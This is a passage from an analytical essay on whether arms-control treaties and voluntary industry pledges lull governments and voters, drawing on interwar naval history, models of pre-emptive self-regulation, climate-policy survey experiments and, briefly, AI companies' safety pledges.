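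Soviet leaders also had reasons to cheat that were unrelated to Western complacency. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed the Americans had given up their weapons. Without inspections, either side could hide violations, and even an honest state had no way to prove its innocence.

The biological weapons case provides strong evidence that a treaty without inspections can give false assurance, but weak evidence that this assurance caused the West to reduce its efforts. A historian could test the second claim by comparing how many analysts and how much money Western agencies devoted to Soviet biological weapons before 1969, between 1969 and 1972, and after 1972. If most of the decline came between Nixon's decision and the treaty, the treaty would not be the main cause.

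### Dodge's argument and Krepon's reply

Dodge makes a broader argument about a century of treaties, including the naval agreements and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of the 1920s. She says that the United States obeys its agreements to the letter and even gives up weapons that would violate only their "spirit". Authoritarian rivals, she argues, ignore the same agreements when inconvenient and use them to restrict the American programmes they fear most.

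She argues that democracies tolerate this because leaders who have promised that a treaty will make people safer don't want to announce that it has failed. As she puts it, "No government wishes to tell the voters they are potentially less safe" than before. Leaders therefore play down violations, and people who object risk being dismissed as alarmists or enemies of peace. This is plausible, and it adds to Iklé's argument by suggesting that the more a leader celebrates an agreement, the more political damage he will suffer if he later admits that the other side is cheating.

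Her evidence that treaties have weakened the United States is less convincing. She says the country stopped nuclear testing in the 1990s after President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and then lost much of its skill in developing and producing warheads. But the last American test was in September 1992, four years before he signed. Congress voted for a moratorium in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty may have helped keep testing from resuming, but it can't have caused the halt.

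Dodge also attributes the West's large military reductions after the Cold War to a belief that trade would make Russia and China more liberal. If that belief caused the reductions, they would probably have happened without any treaty. The foreword by Keith Payne, a co-founder of the institute, creates a similar problem for the claim that treaties lull countries into reduced vigilance. He argues that countries want fewer weapons when political hostility eases, and that arms control becomes possible only then.

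Krepon answers the charge that arms control agreements lull countries into lowering their guard mostly by citing predictions that didn't come true. Robert Strausz-Hupé, a prominent Cold War strategist, warned the Senate that the 1963 test ban was creating a dangerous notion that the world was entering a period of détente. He later predicted that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would "nail down the lid on the coffin of NATO". NATO has since survived for more than half a century and gained many members. But a few failed predictions don't show that vigilance never fell, and Krepon doesn't try to measure it in his short essay.

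He also quotes Henry Kissinger, who defended SALT I at a White House briefing for members of Congress. Kissinger said that the deepest question was whether Americans could trust themselves, and that a country shouldn't need to keep up tension just to pay for weapons it needed anyway. This is a good argument against rejecting a useful treaty only because it might make people feel safer. It is less reassuring about a weak agreement, which has less benefit to offset any complacency.

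Some of Dodge's proposals would be useful even if treaties rarely lull anyone. She wants a "red team" to challenge American negotiators' assumptions, and she wants Congress to demand an analysis of likely violations and what the government would do about each. She admits that such a document couldn't bind later governments. In the inspection game, a plan that makes punishment more likely raises *q*, so the rival cheats less. She also advises presidents to celebrate new agreements less, which would make it easier for them to admit violations.

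Dodge goes further and concludes that the United States would probably be more secure without arms control treaties as it has usually practised them. That is true only if the losses from American restraint exceed everything the treaties provide, including inspections and protection for satellites. Krepon complained in 2014 that critics of arms control were blocking the modernisation of monitoring systems and opposing full funding for carrying out treaties. This policy makes violations harder to find, which is inconsistent with expecting the other side to cheat.

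## Did interwar disarmament lull the democracies before 1939?

Like Dodge's century of treaties, many versions of the charge that arms control lulls democracies begin after the First World War. Britain and the United States spent the 1920s and early 1930s negotiating limits on warships and promising to renounce war, and then faced Germany and Japan with unprepared forces. When President Reagan was considering nuclear reductions, the writer Norman Podhoretz warned that they would end like the naval treaties, in "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side", as Krepon's Arms Control Wonk essay records. The scholar Charles Fairbanks made a similar case, and Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) examines the American side at book length.

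Dodge argues that the treaties did their damage by changing what officials in the democracies debated. They discussed whether a particular German ship complied with the rules when they should have asked what Germany wanted it for. But she concedes that the democracies wanted to disarm anyway, because the war had exhausted them and the Depression then left them short of money. If so, they might have been just as weak without the treaties.

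### What the governments agreed

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 produced the most important treaty. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) gives its limits on battleships and battlecruisers as 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The final text set the American, British and Japanese limits slightly higher, in the same 5:5:3 ratio. Governments could still build any number of smaller warships, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches.

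| Agreement | Parties | Main terms | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Five-Power Treaty, February 1922 | US, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Caps on battleships and aircraft carriers; a ten-year halt to most new battleships; no new fortifications on many Pacific islands | Expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice |
| Kellogg–Briand Pact, August 1928 | Most of the world's states, including Germany and Japan | Renounced war as an instrument of national policy | Never formally ended |
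| London Naval Treaty, 1930 | US, Britain, Japan; France and Italy in part | Caps on cruisers, destroyers and submarines; battleship halt extended to 1936 | Most limits expired at the end of 1936 |
| Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 1935 | Britain, Germany | German fleet limited to 35% of British tonnage | Hitler cancelled it in April 1939 |
| Second London Naval Treaty, 1936 | US, Britain, France | Limits on the size and guns of each ship, but not on the number of ships | Lapsed when war began |

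Governments also tried to limit armies and air forces at the Geneva Disarmament Conference, which opened in February 1932. Hitler withdrew Germany in October 1933, and the talks collapsed the next year without a treaty.

The naval treaties had no inspectors, but they set binding numerical limits on ships, which are hard to hide. Of the agreements in the table, only the Kellogg–Briand Pact was weak in every respect, since it had no limits, verification or penalties. The American diplomat George Kennan, whom Dodge quotes, called it one of the "most meaningless and futile" of all international engagements.

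### Britain cut its forces before it signed

In August 1919, two and a half years before the Washington treaty, the British Cabinet told the armed services to prepare their budgets on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need "no Expeditionary Force" for one. *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* (Peden, 2009) explains that this Ten Year Rule was meant to help the chancellor cut spending and balance his budget. In 1928, when Winston Churchill was chancellor, the government made the ten years restart each day until ministers cancelled the rule.

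The assumption that Britain would not fight a great war for the next ten years was less foolish than it later looked. Germany had just lost its fleet and most of its army. Britain did not enter another great war until September 1939, so the forecast proved correct for any ten-year period that began before September 1929.

| Financial year | British defence spending | US Navy spending | Treaties and events |
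|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | About £190m | About $480m | Washington treaty signed near the end of Britain's financial year |
| 1923–24 | £106m | $330m | Washington treaty takes effect |
| 1929–30 | £113m | $370m | Kellogg–Briand Pact in force; Depression begins |
| 1932–33 | £103m | $350m | Geneva conference under way |
| 1934–35 | £114m | $440m | Hitler in power; naval limits still in force |
| 1935–36 | £137m | $530m | Anglo-German agreement |
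| 1938–39 | £383m | $670m | Washington limits expired |

British defence spending was more than £600 million in 1919–20, and most of the fall from that level came before the Washington treaty. The treaty contributed to the next fall by letting Britain cancel four large warships, but in August 1921, three months before the Washington conference opened, ministers had already appointed a committee to find drastic savings. Spending then stayed at roughly the same level for a decade.

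Ferris (1989), in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, found that governments cut the services' budgets far less between 1925 and 1929 than in the years before or after. If treaties had been making ministers complacent, the deepest cuts should have come in the late 1920s, because Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties in 1925 and signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact in 1928. The deeper cuts came instead during the postwar slump and at the start of the Depression. That suggests that money mattered more than treaties, although the later cuts also followed the Kellogg–Briand Pact and overlapped with the 1930 London treaty.

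British defence spending then rose while the naval treaties were still in force. It grew from £108 million to £137 million between 1933 and 1935, according to the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* says it rose from 2.8% of national income in 1934–35 to 7.7% in 1938–39, and calls this the largest peacetime rise in defence spending in British history.

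The treaties may still have delayed rearmament. The Cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria and attacked Shanghai. But International School History's *The Ten Year Rule* says that rearmament waited until 1934 because the Geneva conference was sitting. A two-year delay would be serious, and this is the best British evidence that disarmament lulled the democracies. The conference wasn't the only cause, though. The Cabinet also told the services that the end of the rule did not allow them to ignore the economic crisis.

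### Armies that no treaty limited

Britain cut spending on its army, which no treaty limited, by more than it cut spending on its navy. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the naval treaties were what weakened Britain. Between 1923–24 and 1932–33, annual spending on the army fell from about £44 million to £36 million, or 18%, while spending on the navy fell from about £53 million to £50 million, or 5%. Prices were also falling, so both cuts were smaller in real terms. Spending on the air force, which no treaty limited either, grew from about £10 million to £17 million.

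The army also came last when Britain rearmed. In 1934, military planners asked for four divisions that could fight in Europe, and the Cabinet reduced their programme. According to Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament, the government did not accept a commitment to fight on the continent until 1939. The army's small size, which the naval treaties can't explain, was a major reason for Britain's weakness in France in 1940.

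The American army is an even clearer case. Congress authorised a force of 280,000 men in 1920, then ordered it cut to 175,000 in January 1921 and to 150,000 that June, five months before the Washington conference opened. For most of the next fifteen years, the army had fewer than 140,000 men.

The comparison between the army and the navy can't rule out that treaties created a general sense of safety, which then affected forces they didn't mention. But that sense of safety can't explain cuts that Congress made before there was a treaty.

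### American shipbuilding below the limits

The United States built fewer ships than the naval treaties allowed. Until 1930, it could have built any number of cruisers, but by the end of 1927 it had started work on only two heavy cruisers, while Japan had started on ten. One historian quoted by Costlow concluded that American naval building failed to keep pace with Japan's from 1921 to 1938, and that this restraint may have tempted Japan into an unrestricted race.

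Costlow says Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships partly because it expected the next treaty to limit or scrap them. This would be a real effect of arms control, but it could happen without the treaties giving Congress a false sense of safety. In 1922, the United States had given up several partly built battleships, so a congressman could sensibly worry about wasting money again even if he thought Japan was dangerous. Some American leaders also feared that building up to the treaty limits would start an arms race.

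Congress had other reasons too, and the desire for a smaller navy predated the treaty that supposedly caused it. An Arms Control Wonk (2012) essay on the conference says that the public was tired of war and that Congress would not have supported a vigorous naval build-up. Senator William Borah of Idaho had tried to cut the navy's budget before the conference, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. President Warren Harding opened the conference by saying that Americans "frankly want less of armament and none of war", and War on the Rocks reports that the line drew loud applause.

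The Kellogg–Briand Pact did not stop Congress from voting for warships, though a promise never to wage war should have made them seem unnecessary if such agreements lulled the democracies. The Senate approved the pact by 85 votes to 1 in January 1929, and within a month it had also passed a bill for fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier. The prospect of another treaty did slow construction. That summer, President Herbert Hoover suspended work on three of the cruisers to help his naval talks with Britain.

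In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt began paying for new warships from a public works fund, partly to create jobs. The Vinson–Trammell Act of March 1934 then authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits, twelve years after the Washington treaty. Supporters of a bigger navy had turned those limits into a target, because they could argue that the country was entitled to ships it was choosing not to build.

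### What the treaties prevented

The treaties did restrict battleships. Britain started building only two between the Washington treaty and the end of 1936, then started two more on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits expired. Fourteen years with so few orders had also weakened the firms that made heavy guns and armour, which slowed rearmament. Obeying the treaty would have had the same effects under a government that completely distrusted Japan.

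Japan accepted similar restrictions. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had planned a much larger fleet, but Costlow quotes him as admitting that the country had no chance of building it. Katō saw the treaty as a way to limit two richer rivals, and his colleagues at home agreed that Japan could not outbuild American shipyards.

The ban on fortifying Pacific islands also mattered, because it left American bases such as Guam exposed. But in February 1939, more than two years after the ban expired, the House of Representatives still refused to pay for harbour works on Guam. Opponents objected because they feared provoking Japan, not because they were relying on the expired treaty.

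Limits on battleships also shifted the competition to other kinds of ships. According to Costlow, Japan built fast, heavily armed cruisers as substitutes for the battleships it had given up. Such a shift can leave a country less secure than it expected, but Japan's rivals could see these cruisers and were free to build their own.

### What people believed about their safety

Leaders oversold the Washington treaty. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, said that it "absolutely ends" the naval race. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes Lord Balfour, who led the British delegation, calling the conference an "absolute unmixed benefit to mankind". The article concludes that it was only a truce. The two leaders' statements don't show what the public or the admirals believed.

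Costlow has better evidence about the British navy. He quotes a study that found the treaty raised expectations of further arms control, so the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers or aircraft while politicians were hoping for large reductions. The treaty changed what officials requested, but it didn't lull the admirals, who wanted the ships and judged that politicians would refuse.

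Winston Churchill said in 1932 that disarmament talks had increased "the suspicions and the anxieties of the nations". Dodge quotes him to show that arms control doesn't improve relations, and the remark supports that claim. But if the talks made governments more suspicious, it is harder to argue that they also made them complacent. Some Japanese officers were furious. On the day Japan accepted its lower naval ratio, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji shouted in tears that, as far as he was concerned, war with America had begun.

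Early surveys of British opinion suggest fear of war more than a sense of safety. In the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, volunteers for the League of Nations Union collected answers from more than 11 million people. About nine in ten favoured reducing armaments by international agreement, and most also supported military action against an aggressor if necessary. The respondents were not a representative sample. Their answers show that they wanted agreements to protect them, but nobody asked them whether existing treaties made them safe.

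Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1936 that he would have lost an election if he had campaigned for rearmament a few years earlier, because the country was so pacifist. He had an interest in blaming voters for the delay. But voters who opposed rearmament because they dreaded another war may not have been reassured by any treaty. Many people expected bombers to destroy cities within days, and some thought that more weapons would make such attacks more likely.

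Modern opinion polls came too late to measure any lull in the 1920s, since the first British ones date from 1937. After Neville Chamberlain returned from Munich in 1938 with a joint declaration signed by Hitler, a poll found that more than four in five people did not believe Hitler's claim to have no further territorial ambitions. American polls had already shown clear majorities for a larger navy by early that year. On this evidence, the public was well aware of the danger by 1938.

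### Ignoring German violations

The Anglo-German agreement fits false assurance best. Germany announced that its battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons. According to Dodge, it displaced 41,700 tons, 19% more. When people asked questions, Thomas Phillips, the Admiralty's director of plans, replied that Britain's main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". He had helped negotiate the agreement, so he also had a motive to defend it. British officials fully accepted the true figure only after the ship sank.

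This false belief about what a treaty was achieving probably put British designers at a disadvantage, because they kept their own new battleships close to 35,000 tons. But it did not make the government relax about the German fleet. Britain roughly doubled its naval spending between 1935–36 and 1938–39. Bolton PAC's *Our enemies are proliferating, so we must adapt* calls the 35% limit a major British concession, and points out that Hitler cancelled a "permanent" agreement in less than four years. The limit was a concession because it replaced the much tighter limits Germany had accepted at Versailles in 1919. Germany still had not built up to 35% when Hitler cancelled the agreement, so the limit itself gave Britain little protection.

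Dodge also says that Germany exceeded the limits of the Washington treaty, but Germany never signed it. In the 1920s Germany violated the Versailles treaty, which the victors could verify with inspectors on German soil. Dodge quotes Philip Noel-Baker, a campaigner for disarmament, who said that this inspection system did not fail but "was never enforced" after 1925. Claremont Review of Books' *Democracy and Arms Control* similarly describes "democratic passivity" towards violations since the 1930s. This is Iklé's problem of what to do after detection. Britain and France often knew that Germany was cheating and chose not to act, so better information would not have made them safer.

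### The historians' dispute

Gibbs, who worked from Cabinet papers, describes appeasement as the product of a national attitude, not a policy that a prime minister forced on the country. He also found that the Chiefs of Staff largely supported it, even though they knew about Germany's weapons and had complained about the Ten Year Rule. Many ministers misjudged Hitler, hoping that concessions would satisfy him. But the Chiefs' planning committee named Germany as the main long-term threat in February 1934, a year after Hitler took power and while the Geneva conference was still going on.

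The Treasury limited how quickly Britain could rearm. Its officials saw a strong economy as a "fourth arm of defence" beside the army, navy and air force, because they expected to win a long war with money, imports and industry. They may have been too cautious, but they were weighing the danger of military weakness against that of economic weakness, and did not think a treaty had removed either.

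Costlow draws two partly conflicting lessons from the period. He says arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made, but also that the Washington treaty helped weaken deterrence by discouraging rearmament. If Britain and the United States would have cut their navies anyway, the treaty can't be responsible for most of their weakness. The two claims are compatible only if the treaty mattered more later, by making it harder to rearm once circumstances had changed. The naval historian John Maurer, whom Costlow quotes, takes this view. He thinks British and American leaders made a serious mistake in the 1930s by trying to preserve the treaty system when its collapse should have prompted them to rearm.

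Costlow supports this with a warning in a Japanese government document from September 1941 that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. He infers that Japan attacked while it still had the chance, which the treaty had helped to create. But the treaty limits had expired almost five years earlier, so Congress and the president chose much of the delay after 1936. The document also shows that Japan was reacting to a huge American building programme, which might have prompted an attack whenever the programme began.

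Other writers think the United States gained from the treaties. In *Naval Arms Control Wins*, Hoffman (1991), a Marine Corps officer arguing against his own naval leaders, judged the treaties largely beneficial. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, also concluded that they generally made the country more secure. Their case is strongest if Congress would not have paid for more ships anyway, because the treaty then limited Japan while the United States gave up little. If fear of Japan would have persuaded Congress to build more, Costlow is closer to the truth. The army cuts of 1921 make that hard to believe for the early years, but it is more plausible after 1931, when Japan was visibly expanding and American leaders still hoped for another naval agreement.

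Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* distinguishes arms control that also tries to settle political disputes from arms control that only limits weapons. The Washington conference was of the first kind, since the powers also made agreements about China and the Pacific. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* attributes the conference's success to the United States, Britain and Japan having temporarily resolved their differences. Leaders therefore had some reason to feel safer in 1922. They erred later, when Japan's aims changed and they were slow to give up the assumptions behind the treaty.

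## When a mild measure crowds out a stricter one

A mild measure can do harm even if it works, when it replaces a stricter one that could have been adopted. For example, a "slow" sign may slow drivers but leave a street without the speed hump it would otherwise have got. *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025) discusses this problem among the criticisms of voluntary schemes. The Kellogg–Briand Pact probably didn't displace a stronger treaty, since Britain had already rejected one with compulsory arbitration and sanctions in 1925.

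A mild measure could crowd out a stricter one by convincing voters that somebody is dealing with the problem, so they stop asking for more. This may have happened when protests against nuclear testing declined after the 1963 test ban. Legislators may also decide that a law would now achieve too little to be worth a political fight, even if voters still want it. Companies may make a pledge because they hope it will affect voters or legislators in these ways.

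### The pre-emption model

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves to prevent a law. In the model, citizens have to spend resources to enter politics, for example on organising and lobbying. Companies can keep them out by making voluntary improvements. This resembles a company keeping a competitor out of its market, except that it works by making citizens better off.

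Suppose a law against pollution is worth 8 to citizens and costs them 5 to win. They campaign for it and gain 3 overall. But if the polluters first take a voluntary step worth 4, the law would add only 4 more. That is less than the cost of winning it, so the citizens don't campaign and keep the 4.

| Situation | Value citizens see in the step | Real value of the step | Cost of winning the law | Do they fight? | What they end up with |
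|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary step | 0 | 0 | 5 | Yes | 3 |
| Real step | 4 | 4 | 5 | No | 4 |
| Empty step that citizens believe in | 4 | 0 | 5 | No | 0 |
| Real step that makes the law easier to win | 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes | 5 |

The companies could have offered slightly less. A step worth 3 leaves 5 to gain, which only just covers the cost of the campaign, and 3 is also what citizens would have had left after paying for the campaign and winning the law. So to stop well-informed citizens from campaigning, companies must leave them at least as well off as winning the law would have. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* similarly notes that crowding out can be beneficial because self-regulation may reduce transaction costs, but only if companies make a genuine effort.

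False assurance removes that protection. Citizens lose whenever they value a step at 3 or more and it is really worth less than 3. If the step is empty, for example, they end up with 0 instead of 3.

A voluntary step can be bad for the wider public even when everyone understands it correctly. Campaigners pay for the campaign, but a law also helps people who never joined it. Suppose the law is worth 8 to the campaigners and 12 to everyone else, and the campaign costs 5. If the campaigners win the law, they gain 3 after paying for the campaign, and society as a whole gains 15. A voluntary step half as good as the law gives the campaigners 4 without a campaign, so they stop, and society gains only 10.

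Companies can also abandon a voluntary step more easily than they can stop complying with a law. If restarting a disbanded campaign would cost 7 instead of 5, companies could reduce the step's value from 4 to 1 without making a new campaign worthwhile.

The last row of the table shows what people who defend modest first steps hope will happen. If some companies have already shown that a precaution is affordable, their competitors can't easily claim that a law requiring it would ruin them. The cost of winning the law might then fall from 5 to 3, and citizens would fight for the remaining 4.

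Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign of a greater threat of regulation, and found that companies responded by releasing less. This supports the idea that companies take real steps when they fear a law, but it doesn't show that those steps prevented one. A large conservation movement might also influence companies in other ways, such as through customers or local newspapers.

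Pre-emption can't explain every voluntary programme. In the 1990s, the US government made many voluntary agreements with companies about greenhouse gases when there was no serious threat of regulation, so the agreements had little to crowd out.

### Green nudges and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments in 2019 on whether a mild climate policy reduces support for a strict one. The mild policy was a "green energy nudge", under which electricity customers would get a renewable plan by default but could opt out. The strict one was a carbon tax of $40 per ton.

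In the first three experiments, the researchers asked people recruited online to imagine they were policymakers. Some could pass the tax or do nothing, while others could pass the tax, a nudge, both or neither.

| Nudge on offer | Respondents | Tax support without the nudge option | Tax support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green energy | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Green energy (repeat) | 401 | 72% | 63% |
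| Green energy, tax described as costly | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy, tax described as costly (repeat) | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Pension savings, tax described as costly | 400 | 44% | 44% |

Adding the green nudge reduced support for the tax every time, although the two falls of about 8 points were not statistically significant. The pension nudge had no effect, which suggests that people weren't just reluctant to pass two policies at once.

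In another experiment, with 1,208 people, the researchers varied the order of the decisions. The carbon tax had 61% support when people decided on it first, but only 43% when they decided on the green nudge first. Similarly, support for higher social security taxes fell from 59% to 41% when people had first considered a pension nudge. Considering a tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. Expertise didn't prevent the effect either. Hagmann and colleagues also surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on public policy, and support for the carbon tax was about 17 points lower when the nudge came first.

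Some of the people who dropped the tax may have understood the choice well, so the nudge could have crowded out the tax without giving them false assurance. The first group wasn't offered the nudge and had to choose between the tax and doing nothing. A person who likes the nudge best, the tax second and doing nothing least would support the tax in that group and drop it in the second, where the nudge was also available.

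The last experiment tested whether people's beliefs about the nudge's effect mattered. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers also told people that the nudge would have little effect on total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%. Support for the nudge hardly changed, at 79% with this information and 82% without it.

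So critics of a weak pledge may be able to keep it from crowding out a law by explaining how little the pledge does. But these people decided immediately after reading the correction. Critics of a real pledge would have to reach people who may have been hearing about its benefits for months.

Even people who knew that the carbon tax was more effective than the nudge became less willing to pass it when the nudge was available, so false beliefs were not the only cause. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised support for the carbon tax to 73%.

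### Household actions

*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (Werfel, 2017) studies how thinking about one's own actions affects support for a tax. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a campaign called setsuden to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel surveyed 12,000 people. Half of them ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken during the campaign, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. The others received either a description of the campaign or no information about it.

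*Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) reports that people who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel's explanation is that the list made them feel they had already done enough. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect, which supports this explanation. But people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, even though they had only stated an opinion.

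Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most actions turned against the tax the most. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people who save a lot of energy may differ from others in many ways.

Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a similar result from New Zealand. The researchers surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties and gave some of them information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. The information reduced their support for climate policy in farming.

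Neither study tested a weak agreement. The studies are relevant to voters who feel they have done their share, but a voter who hears about a company's pledge hasn't done anything.

### Companies' own rules

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) provides the most relevant evidence because it covers voluntary environmental programmes by companies. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, relatively modest programmes reduced all three groups' desire for much stricter government rules.

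The results for activists and officials are especially important. Most voters never campaign for a particular environmental law, so a small change in their opinions might not affect whether it passes. If activists stop pushing and officials lose interest, few of the law's remaining supporters can get it passed.

The crowding-out effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the pledge. If only some companies join, people can still see a need for a law that covers the rest. Recruiting the whole industry makes a pledge more useful but may also make it more likely to crowd out a law.

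These experiments measured what people wanted after hearing about a programme. In real politics, opponents of a pledge would also try to persuade the public, and a company might break its promises.

### Experiments that found no effect or the opposite

Voluntary action can also increase support for a law. People who hear that companies have changed their practices might think the problem is solved, or they might realise that it is serious enough to need a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies that tested this with practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. In these studies, company announcements could increase support for legislation, but the effect depended on people's political orientation.

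*Moderating spillover* also found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely undermined support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. One condition for a negative effect was that the policy appeared to impose costs on individuals instead of industry, and Werfel's carbon tax could easily have seemed to do that. However, Malhotra and colleagues found crowding out for rules that companies would have to follow, so placing the cost on industry may not be enough to prevent it.

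Psychologists have also studied more broadly whether one environmentally friendly act leads to another, an effect they call behavioural spillover. In a 2019 meta-analysis of many experiments, Alexander Maki and colleagues found that encouraging one such act slightly increased people's intentions to do others but had almost no effect, on average, on what they did. The effect could still be positive in some settings and negative in others, but an average near zero makes it unlikely that people generally treat a small good deed as a reason to stop.

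Geoengineering raises a similar worry. It means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and critics fear that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions. In 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues tested this with more than 650 people in Germany, who could spend money on real carbon offsets. Those who had learned about spraying particles bought more offsets than those who hadn't. They may have disliked the idea, or concluded that climate change must be very serious if scientists were considering it.

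Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that Americans who learned about removing carbon dioxide from the air saw climate change as less threatening, which lowered their support for cutting emissions. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues reported in 2019 that people's response to geoengineering depends on how it is described. Those who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change and became less supportive of cutting emissions.

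The same may be true of safety pledges. A pledge could reduce demand for a law if companies present it as proof that their products are safe, but increase demand if they present it as a response to a serious danger. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies* (Raimi, 2021) recommends describing individual actions as steps towards a larger goal. Companies that want to avoid a law have little reason to follow that advice.

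### Responsible Care and the 33/50 programme

The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but at first the programme did not require anyone outside the industry to check that they did. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes self-regulation as a potentially powerful way for an industry to forestall government rules, because it shows legislators that companies can police themselves.

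In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996 and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their industry were also more likely to join, so part of the difference may be a selection effect. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013 and still found that members' plants released about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

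These studies suggest that Responsible Care was close to the empty step in the model, at least for pollution. It may have worked better at preventing accidents, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found in separate research that members had substantially fewer of them. Companies may have had more reason to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys their own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

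Neither result shows that Responsible Care crowded out a law. Congress greatly strengthened the rules on toxic air pollution and chemical accidents in 1990, soon after the programme began.

The industry may have had more success with security. In July 2002, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill on protecting chemical plants from terrorists. The industry association lobbied against it and pointed to the security code it had just added to Responsible Care. The bill died, and Congress did not authorise federal security rules for chemical plants until 2006. The code may have contributed to the delay, but the lobbying alone might have caused it.

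A voluntary programme can also reduce enforcement of existing laws. More than 1,200 companies joined the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme and pledged to cut their emissions of 17 toxic pollutants further than the law required. Innes and Sam (2008) found that regulators scrutinised members less closely, and that companies joined partly because they expected this. They also found that the programme reduced pollution, but Vidovic and Khanna (2007) had argued that the decline in emissions mostly continued an earlier trend. If they are right, regulators relaxed their scrutiny in exchange for improvements that would mostly have happened anyway.

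### Voluntary standards that became law

Legislators sometimes turn a voluntary standard into a binding one. In 1998, European carmakers pledged to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams. In 2009, the European Union adopted a binding limit of 130 grams, which it phased in by 2015.

This case supports both sides of the argument. The pledge gave officials a target and a way to measure progress, and its failure gave them a reason to legislate. But the pledge may also have postponed the law by up to a decade. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay matters less if companies make real improvements in the meantime, and European cars did become more efficient,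 although more slowly than the carmakers had promised.

The example also shows why it's hard to measure crowding out with a list of voluntary standards that became law. Such a list leaves out laws that nobody proposed because a pledge seemed sufficient. A list of pledges that no law followed would be just as misleading, because in many of those cases a law would have failed even without the pledge. Researchers would need to compare similar industries, some with pledges and some without, that faced about the same chance of regulation beforehand.

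### Pledges by AI companies

Nobody appears to have published a survey experiment on whether hearing about AI companies' self-regulation reduces support for AI laws, even in 2025 or 2026, when such pledges got a lot of attention. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, but opinion polls like this can't show what support would have been without the companies' pledges.

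The environmental experiments suggest different answers about whether voluntary AI pledges will crowd out a law. Malhotra and colleagues found the most crowding out when a whole industry joined, and the White House accord of September 2026 covers most of the leading American AI developers. But *Moderating spillover* suggests that crowding out is less likely when people expect companies to pay most of the cost of a law, as they may with an AI law. Legislators can also turn pledges into law. In 2025, California required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks like those that several had already promised to write.

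Researchers could test this with an inexpensive survey that asks three groups whether they support mandatory safety audits. They would ask the first group without mentioning the accord, describe the accord to the second group before asking, and give the third group the same description but add that the accord has no penalties. If support were lower in the second group than in the first, but not in the third, false assurance would be the likely cause. If support were equally low in the second and third groups, people would probably prefer the accord for other reasons, such as a dislike of government regulation.

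## Whether limits at the top encourage risk-taking below them

An agreement can also increase risk even if it works. According to the stability–instability paradox, if two nuclear powers make all-out war between them less likely, each may feel freer to provoke the other in smaller ways, such as by seizing a strip of disputed land.

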